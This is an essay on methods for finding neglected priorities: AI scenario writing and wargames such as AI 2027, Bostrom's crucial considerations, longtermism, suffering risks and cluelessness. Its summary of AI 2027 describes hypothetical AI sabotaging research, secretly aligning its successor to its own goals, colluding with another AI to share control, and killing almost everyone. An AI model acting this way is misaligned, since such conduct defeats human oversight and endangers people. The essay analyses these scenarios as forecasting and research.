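Someone writing a scenario alone controls every actor and can make them all behave conveniently. In a role-play, a different person plays each government or company and has a reason to resist the others. Avin (2024) considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools for exploring the future of AI, if they are realistic and draw on data.

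The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. Each game takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The scenario begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person and China has stolen a copy. In some games the governments do nothing and the company ends up in charge. There are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war.

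These results can't be read as probabilities, because they depend on the players and the rules. Players also can't discover that the theft would never happen, because the game starts after it. A game can show that a player with a plausible job and motives had no good option in a particular situation. RAND, an American research organisation, has run similar exercises for the day after someone builds AGI, and *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on one about a robot insurgency.

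### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Eli Lifland, a co-author, described the work in the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). He wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined them in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. They drew on more than a dozen role-playing exercises, and hundreds of people read drafts. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging.

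In the story, an American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research. During 2027 its AI advances from doing all the company's programming to far surpassing people at every intellectual task. After signs of sabotage by the AI emerge, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they continue at full speed, and misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other they pause for a few months and switch to a safer design, which happens to work.

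The authors did much of the work on their published timeline forecasts late, when moving the story's events by a year would have meant extensive rewriting. Lifland says they therefore made few changes, so the forecasts mostly explain the authors' reasoning rather than provide the basis for the story. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median date was already later than the one in the story.

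The authors also tried to write a safer ending, in which people had enough time to solve alignment even if it took much longer than a few months. Lifland says they couldn't make the international politics believable. That failure was useful because it showed that safety might require more than anyone knew how to get governments to agree to.

### Whether the problems were new

*AI 2027* reached far more people than its authors expected, including US Vice-President JD Vance, who said he had read it. However, the main dangers it describes had been identified before it was written.

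RAND researchers had already published a long report in 2024 on protecting AI models from theft. In the story, the most capable AI secretly designs its successor to serve its own aims. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that a self-improving system would try to preserve its goals. The story also has a few insiders who know what the newest systems can do while the public sees weaker ones. This secrecy would help anyone planning an AI-enabled coup, and Kokotajlo had already called for more openness when he left OpenAI in 2024.

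The scenario's 2028 treaty was probably its least familiar idea. Both governments think they have made peace, but two misaligned AI systems have actually agreed to share control. Even so, LessWrong contributors had discussed for years whether AI systems might cooperate by jointly building a successor with merged goals.

*AI 2027* therefore did more to spread and connect these ideas than to discover them. Connecting them has some value, since a security specialist might know about theft while a safety researcher knows about sabotage. The story showed how theft could shorten a company's lead, and so make its leaders less willing to stop when they found sabotage.

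A better-documented case of writing changing priorities comes from the AI Futures Project. While drafting their next scenario, its staff wanted the story to have the United States and China agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers. They then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. So earlier in the story they added a crash programme to develop it, and the organisation says this changed its policy priorities too.

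Verification wasn't a new idea either. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit had proposed ways to use chips to check whether anyone was secretly training a large model. The writers found that the technology was needed sooner than they had assumed, which they would not have learned from a list of worthy research topics.

### What Kokotajlo foresaw in 2021

*What 2026 looks like* is a better test of foresight because most of the period it covers is over. Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He expected companies to stop relying on ever bigger models and instead run models for longer, in groups he called bureaucracies, where one model passes work to another. This is close to how AI agents now work.

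In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader extracted 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and graded them. The yearly counts below add up to 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong, which differs slightly from the totals printed in the post.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Over half of the story's predictions were right, which is impressive given that Kokotajlo offered it as only one way things might go. But the share falls from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. The marking also took only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the marker changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who by then was working with Kokotajlo.

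The marker had the impression that the technical predictions were better than those about society. Kokotajlo's largest error fits this. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet by 2026, with liberals and conservatives using entirely separate technology. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said he had basically missed this prediction, though he was unsure how much propaganda goes undetected. Automated propaganda was hardly an overlooked risk, since researchers had been warning about it since at least 2018.

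Two less prominent passages are more interesting for someone looking for neglected problems. In one, Kokotajlo predicted that safety researchers would contrive situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and that people would then argue about what the confusing results meant. Collier thinks this certainly happened in 2025. Someone who had taken the passage seriously in 2021 could have started working out in advance what would count as convincing evidence.

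The other passage is about what Kokotajlo called chatbot class consciousness. Chatbots learn from text that includes conversations with and about chatbots, so they might develop a shared account of what they are and what they want without anybody planning it. He says he thought of this only when the story reached that point. Artificial workers who develop a common cause are an old theme (as in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*), but few people in 2021 were asking what real language models would learn about themselves from their training. Researchers have since begun to study whether models trained on stories about misbehaving AI are more likely to misbehave. Nothing suggests that they got the idea from Kokotajlo, so at most he thought of it before they did.

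### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project has graded its scenario *AI 2027* twice. It compares how far each measure has moved with how far it moved in the scenario, so a score of 1 means events are moving at the predicted pace and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on track.

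Individual results varied widely around the average. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.

The 65% also depends on some debatable choices. Counting every prediction equally would give an average of 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category. The length of programming tasks that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical forecast from their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the story began. One of the graders said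 in a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts that this revision was the main reason for the very low score on that measure.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought reality was moving at 70–90% of the story's speed. Part of the rise may come from a change of method, since the group had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The clearest misses were again about how people would respond. In the story, China's leaders merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and make computing power a high priority, and the group thinks it would have heard if this had happened. Its biggest numerical error was overestimating public attention to AI, at least as measured by the survey it had chosen.

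These grades are weak evidence of whether the scenario helps people find risks. OpenAI's revenue could match the story every year without making it any more likely that an AI would align its successor to itself. If superintelligence arrived in 2035, the scenario's dates would be badly wrong, but governments that wanted a pause would still need a way to verify it. An accurate scenario could also be useless if it included only things that people were already preparing for.

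Accuracy does matter indirectly, because a scenario whose near-term predictions fail badly probably rests on a poor understanding of the technology, so its later steps deserve less attention. The pattern of errors matters more than the average accuracy. Both of Kokotajlo's scenarios were more accurate about technology than about society, which matches Muehlhauser's impression of older forecasters. Someone looking for neglected priorities can therefore put more trust in a gap that would exist however the public and politicians reacted than in one that depends on a particular reaction.

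### Studies of scenario writing

Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger tried the method on a larger group in 2024. They asked 119 people, including news readers, technology developers and content producers, to write scenarios about how generative AI might affect the news. The researchers sorted the harms by theme and found that the groups expected somewhat different effects. In a related study, the same researchers asked 106 Americans to write short stories about personal chatbots and explain why the effects they imagined mattered to them.

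People whom AI companies seldom consult described a wide range of harms when they wrote stories. But many of these harms, such as lost jobs and misinformation, were already on most lists of AI risks. Neither study had a comparison group that simply listed harms, so they can't show what the stories added.

Language models can also write scenarios. Julia Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had GPT-4 write stories about harms from generative AI, then rewrite them as if a law required companies to label AI-generated content. They asked 234 people to rate the harms on severity, plausibility and other measures. The raters thought the law would help with harms to jobs and well-being but do little about harms to social cohesion or security. This is an inexpensive way to look for harms that a proposed law wouldn't reduce. The study doesn't show whether a model can generate scenarios about harms that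 people have missed. Because models are trained on existing text, they probably produce familiar harms most easily.

A more decisive experiment would randomly assign people to write scenarios or to spend the same time listing possible harms. Experts who didn't know which method each harm came from would then count those missing from existing catalogues and judge how serious they were. Nobody seems to have published such a test, with either human writers or models.

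### Why detail misleads

If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of coming true. Yet readers often find a detailed story more convincing than a bare claim.

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether adding detail to a scenario made professional forecasters think it more likely. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because it is only one of the ways the first could happen, but the second group's average estimate was about three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for the break,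 which made the break easier to imagine.

Scenarios can also mislead the people who write them. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that working through scenarios could make experts' probability estimates worse. As each future became easier to imagine, they raised its probability without lowering the others to match. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters.

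To see how this works, imagine an expert who gives three competing outcomes chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. After reading a vivid story about each, the expert raises them to 60%, 45% and 35%, which add up to 140%. Dividing each by 1.4 brings the total back to 100%, but the least likely outcome has still risen from 20% to 25%, though the expert has learned nothing new about the world. (These numbers are invented.)

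Readers of *AI 2027* can easily make this mistake. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50%, but many readers will remember the ending in which it kills almost everyone. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. Kokotajlo told Sun that he and his co-authors wrote the events as their best guess at what would happen, and that this separates a forecast from fiction, which people usually write to entertain or to make a point. The distinction is fair, but Alexander then made the text more engaging, which makes it easier to believe regardless of the evidence.

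Stories can also be too ordinary. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the most likely event will never include one, yet over three years at least one is more likely than not (1 − 0.97^36, or about 67%). Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have contained more strange events, although critics would have attacked each one. Leaving out such events is a serious weakness in a method for finding overlooked risks, because people tend not to prepare for unlikely events.

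### Using scenarios to find questions

Defenders of scenarios can accept most of this. Kokotajlo told Collier that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that he sees scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting. On this view, scenarios are meant to produce questions, and a question can be good even if the story that prompted it never happens. The exact story in the ten-step example has an 11% chance of happening, but the missing technology for verifying a pause would matter in any future where rival governments wanted to pause.

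This reply works only if people keep the question the story raises and ignore how likely the story makes the problem seem. In practice, the people who write the scenario often also decide how much money the problem deserves, and Tetlock's result applies to that decision. They could write down their estimates before they start, or ask someone who hasn't read the story to judge how likely the problem is. They can also change the story's dates, countries and companies to see whether the gap is still there.

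Another safeguard is to write several different scenarios. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends judging a strategy by how it performs across several plausible futures, because neither experts nor forecasting methods can reliably pick the right one. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, worked with outside experts to build a set of AI scenarios. For GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, British officials chose six major uncertainties about AI and combined them into five contrasting futures. They left out any British government response so that policymakers could test their own responses.

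Five stories still cover only a small share of the possibilities. Even if each of the six uncertainties had only two possible outcomes, there would be 64 combinations, and a danger that depends on a seventh factor might not appear in any of them. Stories by people who disagree would probably cover a wider range than variations by a single team. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative to *AI 2027*, but Lifland was disappointed by how little good work resulted.

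Readers can identify some of the possibilities that a scenario misses. *AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the scenario for which the group added the verification programme. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader pointed out that it never considers the US government taking over the AI companies, even though voters dislike the companies and a candidate could win support by promising a takeover.

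## Looking for considerations that reverse a plan

Vaughan's third rule for finding Cause X was to look for what Bostrom calls crucial considerations, which can show that a whole plan is pointless or harmful.

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) asked an audience of effective altruists to imagine a hiker in a forest with a map and a compass. The hiker is fine-tuning the route and working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load, then notices that the compass's magnet has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so the work on the route is worthless.

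Bostrom defines a crucial consideration as one that would overturn our conclusions about how to direct our efforts if we took it into account. For people with a fixed standard of value, such as utilitarians, he also gives a narrower definition, which is a consideration that radically changes the expected value of some high-level subgoal. For example, someone who wants to do as much good as possible might adopt the subgoal of speeding up medical research, then find an argument that faster research would do more harm than good. Bostrom keeps the looser definition for arguments against utilitarianism itself, because they concern the goal itself rather than a subgoal.

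Other ideas look important but change nothing on their own. Bostrom calls these "crucial consideration components". The enormous number of insects would be an example, because it matters only if insects can feel something.

### Deliberation ladders

A deliberation ladder is a series of crucial considerations about the same subgoal that point in opposite directions. The EA Forum gives the example of someone who becomes vegan because of how farms treat animals, then hears that buying meat causes more animals to exist and starts eating it again. The person then decides that farm animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, so creating more of them does harm, and becomes vegan again.

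Bostrom built a longer ladder on whether to support more funding for nanotechnology, taking some of the steps from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*.

| Step | New consideration | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy | Fund it |
| 2 | People could also use it to make new weapons of mass destruction | Don't fund it |
| 3 | Somebody will develop it sooner or later, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible ones will get there first | Fund it |
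| 4 | Responsible people are already ahead, so extra money would only leave less time to prepare for the dangers | Don't add funding |
| 5 | Nobody will prepare seriously until a huge project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer, which leaves more time | Push as hard as possible |
| 6 | Superintelligent AI or universal surveillance could remove the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, but nanotechnology would not remove the dangers of AI | Oppose extra funding |
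| 7 | Scientists would resent the opposition and stop cooperating on more specific safety measures | Don't oppose it, and work with the scientists |

The advice reverses six times, and Bostrom saw no reason to think the ladder ended there.

Some of the steps are weaker than others. The third relies on what he calls the technological completion conjecture, that people will eventually obtain every important capability that is technically possible, unless research effectively stops. But "eventually" could be a long time, as the slow progress of molecular manufacturing shows. AI is a partial counterexample to the fifth step. A few people were working on its dangers long before companies spent billions on it, although most of the safety work came later.

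The first six steps are about whether the world would be better with more funding for nanotechnology, while the last is about what a small group with little influence over national budgets should do. If the group had started with that last question, it might have skipped most of the ladder. Bostrom leaves influence aside at first because he wants to know whether more funding would be good before asking who can bring it about. This makes sense if many decisions depend on the answer, but a group can spend months on a question that doesn't affect anything it can do.

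Bostrom expects ladders to be especially common for utilitarians who take the whole future into account. Billions of people have tried to have a healthy family and a successful career, and others have learned from the results. Nobody has had that sort of feedback on attempts to improve the next billion years.

### Searching for the facts that would change the sign

The definition suggests a procedure, though the talk does not set one out. The searcher states the goal and the subgoal, lists what the subgoal's value depends on, and asks which facts would make that value negative. The searcher then investigates those facts before working out any details.

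A funder's plan to make AI turn out well by training more safety researchers could backfire if many of them went on to make AI more capable instead. Bostrom considered a similar worry in an interview, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015). He argued that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and another 100 to AI development would still be substantially good, even if faster AI development was bad, because the safety field was so much smaller. If, for illustration, 50 people worked in safety and 10,000 in development, the safety field would triple and the development field would grow by 1%. The argument gets weaker as the safety field grows, and it assumes that the extra developers are not unusually influential.

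The arithmetic shows why it is worth checking such facts early. Take a plan worth +100, and a new argument that would make it worth −200 if it were right. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) If the funder gives the argument a 30% chance of being right, the plan's expected value falls to

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−200) = +10

If the funder could find out whether the argument is right before starting, they would go ahead with the plan 70% of the time and drop it otherwise, for an expected value of 70. Finding out is therefore worth up to 60, six times the plan's expected value without that information. Effective Altruism Concepts' *The importance of crucial considerations* defends searching for such arguments on these grounds, as a way to maximise the value of research.

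Bostrom advises people to change their estimates less than a new argument seems to require. If crucial considerations keep turning up, the latest one is probably not the last. In the example, suppose that even if the argument is right, a later one has a 50% chance of restoring the plan's value to +100. The bad outcome is then worth −50 on average instead of −200, and the plan's expected value rises from +10 to +55.

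But later arguments could also weaken the original case for the plan. Suppose that if the first argument is wrong, there is still a 50% chance that another will reduce the plan's value from +100 to −200. The plan is then worth −50 on average whether the first argument is right or wrong, so it is worth −50 overall. The chance of further reversals is therefore not a reason to prefer the old plan, though Bostrom's advice is sensible for anyone tempted to take a new argument at face value.

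In his slides, Bostrom compares the right attitude towards such considerations to "quiescence search" in computer chess. A program that stops calculating after its queen takes a pawn will count the pawn as a gain, and may miss that it is about to lose the queen. Programs therefore keep calculating until the exchange of pieces is over. By analogy, a funder should be slow to move money while new arguments are still reversing the answer, though in philosophy it is much harder to tell when the reversals have ended.

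### The long-run future

The crucial consideration that has redirected the most money is the argument that most of what matters lies in the far future. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, there could be about 10^16 future lives of normal length, a figure Bostrom used in 2013. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

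In 2003 he had used similar reasoning to reverse an argument for faster technology, which was that every year of delay seems an enormous loss if the future is enormous. A delay of 10 million years would lose at most 1% of a future that lasts a billion years or more, so it would be worth accepting to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. In the 2014 talk he condensed this into a rule of thumb, which is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

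Some people reject the premises because they think an action can only be good or bad for those who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create 10^16 people harms nobody. Others doubt that anyone can predictably affect the far future. Christian Tarsney modelled the second objection in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. He found that the case for longtermism, the view that the far future should largely determine what we do, holds up well if people simply maximise expected value, but that under some plausible assumptions it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

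The argument changed spending. For several years, Open Philanthropy grouped its grants on AI and pandemics under longtermism. In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed over $100 million to improving the long-term future before the exchange collapsed. Some of this work would probably have attracted money anyway, since a pandemic or a misaligned AI could also kill people alive now.

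### Which technologies should come first

Even if people will eventually develop every important technology, they can influence the order. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce existential risk, which he calls differential technological development. To apply this, he looked for "signposts". A signpost is a quantity that people have good reason to want more or less of, and they can easily tell whether an action increases it. "Expected value" is a useless signpost because nobody can observe it. The number of people in a room is easy to observe, but it's hard to say whether more would be better.

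He tentatively favoured faster progress on controlling AI, biological enhancement of human intelligence and international cooperation, and slower progress in AI, nanotechnology and, less confidently, synthetic biology. He was undecided about economic growth. He thought the growth of effective altruism looked robustly good, but even that is debatable, because in 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, which became one of the companies racing to build more capable AI.

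He also preferred slower progress in computer hardware. Faster computers would probably bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and might let people build it by brute force without understanding what they were doing. He said this argument was not decisive, because someone who expected nanotechnology to cause extinction soon might want AI as early as possible. No major funder seems to have paid to slow down chip-making for his reasons, and technology companies' spending on hardware has since risen enormously. Open Philanthropy asked him in 2015 which technologies it would be risky to speed up, but the notes record only his advice and not how the funder used it.

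Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. He considered only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. Building it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, then gives a longer expected life than never building it as long as

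(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if x is below about 97%. When he allowed for waiting while safety improves, the best policy was often to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before full use, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, criticised this in *Full speed ahead* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent. Bostrom had warned in his forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an overall judgement would need to include other important factors. In his 2003 calculation, which included all possible future people, reducing risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of 10 million years, but if only existing people count, even a very high risk can be worth taking. Whom to count is therefore itself a crucial consideration, and more facts about AI won't settle it.

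### When saving the future could increase suffering

Preventing extinction preserves the bad parts of the future as well as the good ones. Tomasik argued in 2011 that if people settle space, they might spread wild animals to other planets or run vast numbers of suffering digital minds. Researchers now call the possibility of suffering on this scale a suffering risk, or s-risk. The argument has the same structure as the vegan's ladder, since more lives are an improvement only if those lives are good enough.

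Suppose, for illustration, that the future has an 80% chance of being good, worth +100, and a 20% chance of being terrible, worth −400. Its expected value is then 80 − 80 = 0, so preventing extinction has no expected benefit for future people. If suffering is given extra weight, the expected value is negative. *Axiological Cluelessness*, a preprint, finds that a strong form of ignorance about whether the future will be good makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

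Few people conclude that extinction would be welcome. Most of those who take suffering risks seriously try to make the worst futures less likely, such as by studying how AI systems might come to threaten or fight each other. That work is useful even if the future will probably be good. Bostrom himself acknowledged that if some "hell scenario" was a serious danger, it might be worth accepting slightly more existential risk to avoid it.

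This argument has changed some spending, though far less than the case for the long-run future has. In 2013 a few effective altruists founded a research group, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, mainly to work on suffering risks. The cause remains unresolved because nobody knows how likely such futures are or whether the research lowers the risk.

### Infinite ethics and the simulation argument

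Two other ideas on Vaughan's list would change almost everything if they were right, but have had little practical effect.

Infinite ethics concerns what to do if the universe is infinite, in which case it might contain infinitely many happy beings and infinitely many suffering ones. Curing someone's illness would leave the total unchanged, because infinity plus one is still infinity, so someone who cared only about the total would have no reason to do anything. Even a small chance that the universe is infinite can make expected values infinite or undefined. Philosophers have proposed repairs, such as comparing outcomes region by region across space and time. Under this method, an action that helps somebody and harms nobody makes the world better even though the total is the same. The method mostly restores the advice people would have followed anyway.

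The simulation argument, which Bostrom published in 2003, is about whether we live in a computer simulation. Let f be the share of civilisations like ours that go on to simulate their ancestors, and N the average number of simulated histories that each of them runs. The share of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is then

fN / (fN + 1)

If one civilisation in a thousand did this and each ran a million simulations, the share would be about 99.9%. Anyone who denies that we are almost certainly simulated must therefore believe that almost no civilisations get that far, or that almost none of the civilisations that do would want to run such simulations.

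It is not clear what anyone should do differently if we might be living in a simulation. Bostrom thought that people in a simulation should mostly carry on as normal. Tomasik later argued that the possibility weakens the case for focusing on the long-run future, because a simulation might end soon and its inhabitants could then affect only the near term. His argument could be important, but it doesn't seem to have changed any funder's budget.

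Bostrom still considered such topics "relevant and important" in 2026, though he left them out of his paper on timing because they are harder to analyse. A defender could add that both ideas may become useful when combined with one more discovery, and that the research costs very little. That is a fair case for employing a few philosophers, but not for rearranging a budget now.

### Does this amount to a method?

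One reader of *Three Heuristics for Finding Cause X* saw no good way to search systematically for crucial considerations. The reader suggested instead comparing a wider set of possible worlds, including worlds where different philosophical theories are true, and noting which considerations depend on which.

The four steps above answer part of this objection. For example, the value of preventing extinction depends on how large the future would be, how good it would be, whether anyone can lower the risk, and whether some other danger would kill everyone anyway. A searcher who asks what could make the future bad overall will think of suffering risks almost at once. This is an easy test of the steps, though, because the answer was already known.

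The steps would probably not have produced the simulation argument. Nobody listing what the value of a malaria programme depends on would think to write "we are not in a simulation". The procedure can find reversals that depend on assumptions the searcher can state, but it is little help with assumptions nobody has noticed.

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Informed Consideration* describes a stage of its 2019–2020 research in which staff examined an idea without predetermined questions, partly to catch crucial considerations that its other methods might miss. That seems sensible, but a stage without set questions is closer to an instruction to keep thinking than to a method, so the objection still partly holds.

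### Paralysis and cluelessness

Someone who takes these considerations seriously may find it hard to act at all. Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that colleagues can send announcements more easily. The list saves time, but its main effect on the world might be to speed up AI very slightly, in which case the secretary may have made things worse.

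As partial remedies, he suggested that people avoid acting hastily, especially in ways they can't undo, and invest in more analysis. He also suggested helping civilisation to deliberate better and use its powers more wisely before it acquires more of them. Someone unsure which moral theory is right can imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and do what the delegates would agree on. People who despair of working out what is best for the cosmos can give more weight to nearer and more convenient aims.

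None of these remedies is completely safe. Waiting has drawbacks when other people are going ahead, and more analysis may only turn up more considerations. Bostrom admitted that a crucial consideration could also count against building wisdom, though he thought building it was a reasonable guess. Keeping options open is probably the best remedy, because it is useful whichever plan the next argument supports.

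Philosophers have developed a more general version of the worry, which they call cluelessness. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, illustrate it with a choice between two charities, adapted from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. One donation saves a child from malaria (worth 10), and the other grants a wish to a critically ill child (worth 1). Saving lives might also affect whether future generations run out of resources, an outcome worth −100 if they do and +50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but could be anything from 30% to 80% if the donor saves the life. The wish is then worth

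1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6

while the malaria donation is worth anything from −60 to 15. If the donor has no reason to choose one probability in the range over another, neither charity is clearly better. The numbers are invented, but they show how uncertainty about distant effects can swamp a large and obvious difference.

Kollin and colleagues propose setting aside the beneficiaries about whom the donor is clueless and deciding based on the rest. That leaves 10 against 1, so their rule favours the malaria charity. They think this approach generally favours helping people soon over trying to shape the far future, because efforts to shape it can easily backfire. For example, research on new pathogens might help prevent pandemics or help someone build a biological weapon. A drawback is that the rule can rank three options in a circle, with each better than the next, though they describe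 a way to stop this from leading people to give up value for nothing.

MacAskill and fellow philosopher Hilary Greaves had argued that our uncertainty isn't that severe. For instance, they thought no reasonable range of estimates would include an estimate that $100 spent on reducing AI risk saves only 0.001 lives in expectation. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, takes the worry further. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we would need to expect that an ideally informed version of ourselves would judge its total consequences to be better. DiGiovanni argues that we can't justify that expectation, because we have never thought of some important possibilities and understand the rest too coarsely. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism can't tell us which action to prefer, though other values, such as honesty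 and compassion, still can.

In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of this argument, with prizes funded by Macroscopic Ventures, according to the forum's call for papers (*CFP*). Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays and that the judges withheld the top prize of up to $50,000 because none had significantly changed their minds. The judges' decision is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and another, Jesse Clifton, had co-written *Bracketing Cluelessness*.

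The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even clueless altruists can rule out some actions. If an action isn't the best under any set of probabilities they consider reasonable, some random mixture of the alternatives will do better under all of them. Clifton replied that being best under one set is very weak support, because the same action may look terrible under another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on some assumptions but far worse on others than leaving to campaign for a pause.

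Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed that preferences between actions should come in degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the charity example, the midpoints are 6 and −22.5 and the half-widths are 0 and 37.5, which gives a preference of 28.5 / 37.5 = 0.76 for granting the wish. Bracketing instead favours the malaria charity.

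Aldred, who helped run the competition, calls DiGiovanni's argument "the most crucial consideration since longtermism". So far it seems to have influenced little spending beyond the prizes and some researchers' salaries. It may matter less for AI than for other causes. A reader of the forum post on *Bracketing Cluelessness* pointed out that many longtermists think AI may soon kill the people who receive bed nets, so a donor can't set AI aside as a concern about the far future. The donor would still need to know whether a particular safety project makes those deaths less likely, but that question concerns the next decade or two, and people can learn from the results.

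## Inverting what most experts assume

Searching for crucial considerations works best on assumptions the searcher can already state. Experts are a good source of these, because every field relies on assumptions its members rarely defend.

To invert a consensus, the searcher writes down the assumptions behind a field's priorities and negates them one at a time. For each negation, the searcher asks what would become urgent if it were true, and why the experts would have missed it. The second question rules out most of the nonsense. For example, plenty would become urgent if vaccines didn't work, but it is very hard to explain how so many large trials could have gone wrong in the same direction.

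### An assumption about AI in 2015

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Many AI researchers thought the risks from advanced AI were too remote to study. This view combines several assumptions, and a searcher can negate each one separately. The table is a reconstruction, and hindsight makes it easier to fill in.

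| Assumption | Negation | What would become urgent | Why experts might have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is many decades away | It could arrive within 20 years | Forecasting, and training safety researchers early | They built narrow systems for a living and remembered decades of broken promises |
| Nobody can usefully study the risks yet | Small versions of the problem already exist | Experiments on programs that exploit badly chosen rewards | They treated such behaviour as an ordinary bug |
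| More capable systems will be more useful | They might pursue the wrong goal more effectively | Ways to specify and check a system's goals | Existing systems were too weak to do much harm |

The opposite of what most experts assume can matter even if it is unlikely to be true. If researchers need, say, fifteen years to develop safety methods, they have to start well before anyone is sure when the technology will arrive.

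In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Taken together, the 352 who replied gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within nine years, and a 50% chance within 45 years. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. About 48% wanted society to give safety research more priority, and 12% wanted less.

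Only about a fifth of the researchers replied, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. Still, a 10% chance within nine years is hardly remote. A searcher only had to ask these experts for numbers and take the answers seriously, not contradict them. It helps to check how many experts hold an assumption before inverting it.

### Graham's questions

Some assumptions go unstated because doubting them is embarrassing. The programmer and essayist Paul Graham suggests several questions for finding them in *What You Can't Say* (2004), starting with whether you have any opinions you would be reluctant to express in front of your peers. If you have none, he thinks you probably believe whatever the people around you believe, including their mistakes.

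He also recommends looking at statements that get people into trouble and asking whether they could be true. If Galileo had said that people in Padua were ten feet tall, the church would have thought him a harmless eccentric. Another clue is a label that people use to dismiss a claim without arguing that it is false. In 1940 Churchill's supporters called any argument against his war policy "defeatist", which discouraged people from asking whether the argument was right.

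Another test is whether other times and places consider a prohibited act harmless. Graham gives the example of a Harvard brochure from the early 1990s that told staff not to compliment colleagues or students on their clothes. He thinks the rule was probably a mistake, because few other cultures would object to "nice shirt".

The question about labels would have worked for AI. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse. A searcher following Graham would have treated the label as a reason to examine the warning.

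But people also get angry at false and harmful claims, such as slanders against a minority, so anger is a poor guide to truth. Graham's questions would also miss the many neglected problems that aren't taboo, such as lead in turmeric.

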